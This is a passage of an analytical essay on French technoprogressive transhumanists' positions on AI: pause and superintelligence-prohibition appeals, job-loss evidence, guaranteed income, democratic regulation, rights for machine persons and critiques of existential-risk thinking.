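Thürler concludes that people should stop trying to compete with AI and design AI that aligns with human values, which he calls the greatest challenge in human history. He does not explain how to do this or who would decide which values count. His best argument, that superhuman AI is likely to arrive before useful implants, also applies to alignment, because superhuman AI may well arrive before anyone has solved it. This is a reason to seek more time, but his article contains no proposal for doing so.

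### The appeals for a pause and a prohibition

Neither the AFT, Roux nor Coeurnelle appears to have taken a public position on the 2023 pause letter or the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, issued both appeals, which overlap with technoprogressive ideas.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic disruption. It said that decisions about whether to build minds that could replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Most of these positions are consistent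 with technoprogressive views.

One of the letter's footnotes would have been harder for a transhumanist to endorse. To show that society can hold back a dangerous technology, it lists human cloning, changes to the human germline and eugenics among its precedents. Many transhumanists want to permit germline changes, which are genetic changes that children inherit, and the Technoprogressive Declaration itself supports "genomic choice".

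The letter also complicates the TESCREAL argument. Its first footnote cites a well-known paper that Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, next to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This did not win over the letter's opponents, and Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported criticism that tied it to longtermism, much the same accusation made against the AI companies it was meant to restrain.

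The appeal of October 2025 is shorter and, for technoprogressives, easier to accept. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Requiring public buy-in gives the public a say even if the engineers are satisfied. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), the first 700 or so signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the total later passed 134,000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, regarded it only as a demand for adequate safety measures, not as a ban in the usual sense.

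The second appeal also has transhumanist opponents. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* dismisses it as a waste of time because the first one failed to bring about a pause, and the big laboratories went on releasing stronger models. It argues that superintelligence research is too entangled with financial, military and geopolitical interests for signatures to stop it. This is a reasonable forecast of how companies will respond to a voluntary request, but a weaker objection to a legal prohibition, which would not depend on their goodwill. A prohibition would, however, need the cooperation between countries that the AFT endorsed in 2014.

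## Jobs, guaranteed income, regulation and rights for machines

The Technoprogressive Declaration names AI in only one clause, which is about work. The version that Hughes published in 2014 argues that the economic system needs radical reform because AI, robotics and other technologies "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create" and old people are living longer. It adds that nobody should have to toil for a living, and calls for every human being to have a guaranteed income, healthcare and access to education throughout life.

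They did not explain how longer lives support the demand. They may have been thinking of pensions, which become harder to fund as retirements lengthen and fewer people earn wages. Coeurnelle was more optimistic at the same conference, according to a hostile account by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that campaigns against industrial technology. He reportedly predicted that a society of very long-lived people would be richer, because they would work for longer and cost less to care for. People could not work for longer if machines had taken their jobs.

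Roux came closer to reconciling the two trends in his 2017 lecture. He said that the usual sequence of school, training, job and retirement gives people roughly one chance to succeed. He suggested that very long lives could replace it with repeated cycles of training and "activities", a word that could include unpaid work, and let people start again from nothing many times. He did not propose a guaranteed income in the lecture, although the repeated training would need funding.

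In November 2017, participants at the TransVision conference in Brussels agreed on several clarifications to the Declaration. One limits the complaint about work to "toil" and adds that hard work "can bring many benefits, both socially and personally". The AFT's members did not vote on this wording, and the press release that Roux and Coeurnelle signed about the conference quotes a different clarification, on material abundance and "time for creativity". The correction is still sensible, because an income can replace wages but not the skills and company that many people get from a job.

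### The evidence on jobs

The first premise concerns the balance between jobs lost and jobs created, so examples of lost jobs cannot prove it. Cyril Gazengel, a computer engineer in banking and one of the AFT's staff, relied on such an example in *The Labor Transition* (2014), an article that Roux posted for him on the IEET's site. He cited the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which announced plans in 2011 to replace a million workers with robots. Foxconn still employs several hundred thousand people.

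The premise was wrong in 2014. French unemployment was about 10 per cent when the AFT signed and had fallen to about 7 per cent by early 2023. It is harder to say whether the premise has started to come true since ChatGPT was released, and two of the strongest studies from 2025 suggest different answers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used the records of a large American payroll company to track employment by age and occupation. In the August 2025 version, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, as did overall employment.

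In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either by 2024, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

Both results could be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which hurt young programmers independently of AI. Neither study found that AI was destroying more jobs than it created. Their data end by mid-2025, and AI has become far more capable since, so the studies are better evidence that the signatories were wrong about the timing than that their forecast was wrong.

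### Does a guaranteed income need the premise?

Thomas Paine made the best-known early argument for such payments. In 1797 he proposed giving everyone a sum of money at 21 and a pension from 50, on the grounds that the earth had once been common property and its owners owed everyone else a share. In *Le revenu universel, de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman*, published in Le Monde, Riché (2026) asked whether the technology bosses who now promote a basic income have the same motives as the philosophers and economists before them. Hughes has since made an argument about text that is close to Paine's about land. Hughes argues that billions of people supplied the labour on which companies built large language models, so they deserve some of the profits, even with full employment.

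The principle of freedom from toil doesn't depend on job losses either, but the cost of applying it does. If machines cannot clean hospitals, a generous income for everyone means either much higher pay for cleaners or dirty hospitals. The premise of job losses therefore affects how large a guaranteed income can be more than whether there should be one.

A common objection from the left is that basic-income schemes assume full employment is out of reach and give up the right to a job. LCR-La Gauche's *Le monde merveilleux du revenu universel* makes this objection, though it accepts that a society should guarantee everyone a decent income. The objection applies to the Declaration as written, but not to an argument based on common ownership.

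Gazengel was more cautious than the Declaration about timing. In *The Gradual Disappearance of Jobs*, written for the AFT's site after Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, he argued that introducing one too early could penalise people who work. He preferred to start with a negative income tax, under which the state pays people part of the gap between their earnings and a threshold. If the threshold is 1,500 euros a month and the state pays half the gap, a person with no earnings receives 750 euros, while a person who earns 1,000 receives 250 and ends up with 1,250. Gazengel would move to a basic income only when robots could also do the low-paid manual jobs that are still hard to automate.

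The two schemes are closer than he suggests. If the state pays everybody 750 euros and taxes all earnings at 50 per cent, the person who earns 1,000 again ends up with 1,250 and has the same incentive to work. The practical difference is that people don't have to claim a basic income. Gazengel regarded the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit, as a basic form of negative income tax, and about a third of the people entitled to it do not claim it.

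He also wanted to tie the basic income to GDP, so that it would shrink in a crisis and force people "to question their behaviors". France's GDP fell by more than 7 per cent in 2020 because of a pandemic. Under his rule, a monthly payment of 750 euros would have fallen by over 50 euros just as workplaces closed, which is hard to reconcile with guaranteeing an income. The link is more attractive when the economy is growing, since everybody would automatically share in any growth that AI produced.

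### Enhancing workers instead

Laurent Alexandre, whom the AFT publicly rebuked in 2018, shares this fear but rejects a universal income. In an article that Worldcrunch translated, he argues that people will have to become more intelligent to compete with AI, through interventions before birth or directly on the brain, and that schools will come to see this as normal. "We don't need a universal income; we need universal brain development," he writes. He presents this as the egalitarian position, arguing that small differences in IQ now lead to huge differences in pay and influence, and that intellectuals who refuse to discuss them are protecting their own privileges. He expects cognitive improvement, unlike taxation, to narrow these gaps.

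Shaïman Thürler replied in an article for the AFT's site that enhanced workers would lose to AI anyway, because it does not sleep or take breaks, thinks fifty times faster than people and can copy itself instantly. He also dislikes the goal, because it treats work as an absolute necessity. When the tractor arrived, he argues, society reorganised itself so that farm workers no longer had to spend fourteen hours a day in the fields, and nobody tried to give them giant wheels.

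The tractor example is a good answer to Alexandre's remedy, but it is a poor precedent for the end of work, because most of the people who left the land took jobs in factories and later in offices, as Gazengel recounts in his own history of automation. The speed of machines alone would not make human labour worthless either. As long as computing power is scarce, it is profitable to use it where its advantage is greatest and hire people for the rest. But their wages might not be enough to live on, so a guaranteed income might be necessary even if everyone who wanted a job had one.

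Alexandre's more recent advice is less drastic. In an interview with 21News, he recommended teaching oneself, taking very short courses and mastering AI tools. People can start doing these things now, unlike brain enhancement, but skill in directing an AI loses its value once the AI needs little direction.

### Democratic control

In 2017 the participants in Brussels expanded on the Declaration's call for good regulation, universal access and cooperation between countries. They wanted political representatives who regularly answer to the public, a free press, independent judges, and a democracy in which the community's "best insights" prevail over its loudest and richest voices. They also wanted regulation to be "adaptive and agile, rather than heavyweight and anachronistic".

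They grouped these improvements in resilience, solidarity and democracy under the name "super society", which they placed alongside three "well-known transhumanist intentions": superlongevity, superintelligence and super wellbeing. The collective text therefore treats superintelligence as a goal, without any safety condition. The word may cover enhanced human minds as well as machines, but the goal is in some tension with Thürler's warnings.

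An official applying these clauses to an AI company would soon have to fill in gaps. Parliaments, the European Union or a world body could each claim final authority. The clauses prohibit nothing and do not specify whether a company needs a licence to train a powerful model or only to sell it for uses such as medicine. Elections every four or five years are also a slow check on companies that release several models between them.

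The AFT has no well-known position on the EU's AI Act or on French AI policy. Other bodies have been more specific. In March 2023 the French Senate's European affairs committee unanimously supported a list of prohibited practices in what became the AI Act. In March 2026 an American coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 34 principles. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, they include a moratorium on superintelligence until science has shown it to be safe, mandatory off-switches, and a ban on systems that replicate or improve themselves.

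"Adaptive" rules have some merit. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add provisions on general-purpose models before they adopted it in 2024. But "adaptive" can describe a regulator that waives rules at a company's request as well as one that tightens them quickly. Roux was firmer in his lecture, where he defended a reasonable use of the precautionary principle and called for more testing before sale. Even a rule requiring such testing would not cover an AI that its developer uses only internally.

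Hughes, speaking for himself and not for the AFT, has gone further than the Declaration he helped draft. In *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, an IEET essay from the months after the November 2024 American election, he called the EU's rules "a good start" and proposed experimenting with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with regulating them as public utilities. He expected a small but growing basic income to become inevitable, and wanted stronger international institutions to deal with AI risk. Yet he also listed AGI among the "moonshot" opportunities for public investment, next to reversing ageing. Public ownership would change who profits from AGI and who decides how to use it, but a public laboratory could still lose control of it.

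By April 2026 he was wondering how far to go along with a left that had turned against AI. In an episode of his podcast, Technoprogressive Hub, he and two colleagues discussed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to restrict data centres. According to the episode's notes, opposition to AI is "Luddite, not technoprogressive", but technoprogressives may have to accept some of it to win the left over to safety and regulation. Later that month he welcomed several American politicians, including Ro Khanna and Alex Bores, whose proposals he considered technoprogressive. The announcement of *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, a September conference that his institute planned with the London Futurists, still included the question of how society can wisely decide which technologies to encourage and which to constrain.

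### Persons "human or not"

The 2014 signatories also promised to work for "the expansion of rights to all persons, human or not". According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, Hughes explained at the conference that opponents of transhumanism defend the human being, while transhumanists care about the person, and that an AI could be a person. The 2017 participants were more explicit, writing that they "stand ready to extend the rights of personhood" to animals and "synthetic life forms" as technology gives them greater "sentience and sapience".

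Sentience is the capacity to feel, and sapience is roughly understanding or wisdom. The promise depends on both, so an AI that outperformed every mathematician would have no claim under it if it felt nothing. The participants did not specify how much of either is enough or who should test for it. Asking the machine will not settle the matter, since an AI trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Roux said in 2017 that consciousness without a biological body did not seem impossible in the long run, but was probably very far away.

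If it does come, the clause on rights could undermine the clause on work. People could hardly welcome being freed from work if the machines doing it were persons who had never agreed to it. Gazengel raised a version of this problem in 2014, when he discussed the economist Robin Hanson's idea that digital copies of people's minds might earn a living for the originals. He wrote that the copies could become conscious enough to refuse, leaving the originals without an income. Engineers might avoid the conflict by building only machines that feel nothing, but they would first have to know what makes a machine feel.

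Software also differs from every other candidate for personhood because its owner can copy it. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most servers could decide an election. Personhood need not include a vote, since children are persons and cannot vote, but it would normally include some protection against being killed, which would complicate a rule requiring off-switches. A switch that paused the system and preserved its memory might satisfy both the rule and that protection. The signatories promised rights to all persons but an income only to every *human being*, so, whether or not they intended it, an owner could not collect more incomes by copying software.

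### The freedom to refuse

Pièces et main d'œuvre published its account of the Paris conference as a pamphlet in February 2015. The narrator is a melancholy cyborg from the year 2211 who travels back to find out why humanity gave itself up. Much of the pamphlet is mockery, including of people's teeth and clothes. The cyborg learns that being a left-wing transhumanist means wanting everyone to finish with humanity together, with a universal income guaranteed "for eternity".

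The pamphlet's serious argument is about choice. Transhumanists promise that technology will revolutionise everything and that nobody will have to adopt it, but people who refuse it must still live in the society it has changed. Smartphones were optional in 2014, yet people without one were losing touch with those who organised their lives through their phones. The pamphlet quotes Alexandre's prediction that parents who object to selecting embryos for intelligence will soon give in if they don't want their children to be the servants of the others. When Roux told deaf people who had declined cochlear implants that their fight was also his, the cyborg remarked that he would have said the same to deaf people who had accepted them.

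Technoprogressives have recognised part of the problem. Gazengel accepted human enhancement only if society does not ostracise those who refuse it. The AFT's best reply is the guaranteed income that the pamphlet ridicules, because people who can live without a job can turn down an implant that an employer demands. Money will not help them if the tax office deals only with smartphone users, so the law would also have to preserve alternatives to the smartphone, as France's public rights defender has urged for government services.

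That kind of arrangement doesn't work for superintelligence, because nobody can opt out of a world that contains it. Only a collective refusal would be meaningful. Roux called in his lecture for the widest possible democratic debate, but the Declaration includes no procedure for the public to end such a debate by saying no. Opponents like Pièces et main d'œuvre see a debate without that option as merely a way of getting people used to the result.

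### Whose values define the risk?

The second objection comes from Cremer and Kemp (2024), who want to reform the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that the field's dominant approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most total well-being. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

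Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true, but argue that a small, well-funded minority should not choose for everyone which risks are worth taking. They recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what would make the future valuable, and giving the public a larger part in judging the answers.

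The charge applies only partly to the AFT. The Declaration refers to natural and man-made threats, without any calculation about future posthumans, and it too calls for more democracy. However, the people behind it were not entirely independent of wealthy donors. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, American transhumanist organisations, including the foundation of the millionaire Martine Rothblatt, paid for the 2014 conference.

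A good reply is that people who reject transhumanism also fear losing control of AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration included Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The institute campaigns for such oversight and asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large majority.

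This answers the suspicion that only transhumanists have a reason to worry. It does not justify Bostrom's definition, and it gives the AFT some uncomfortable allies. The preamble to the Pro-Human AI Declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Technoprogressives want people to be free to alter themselves but do not want machines to replace humanity, so they could support the coalition's demands for human control but not its preamble. The separation that Cremer and Kemp recommend would make such an alliance easier, because its members could work to prevent human extinction without first agreeing on what human beings should become.
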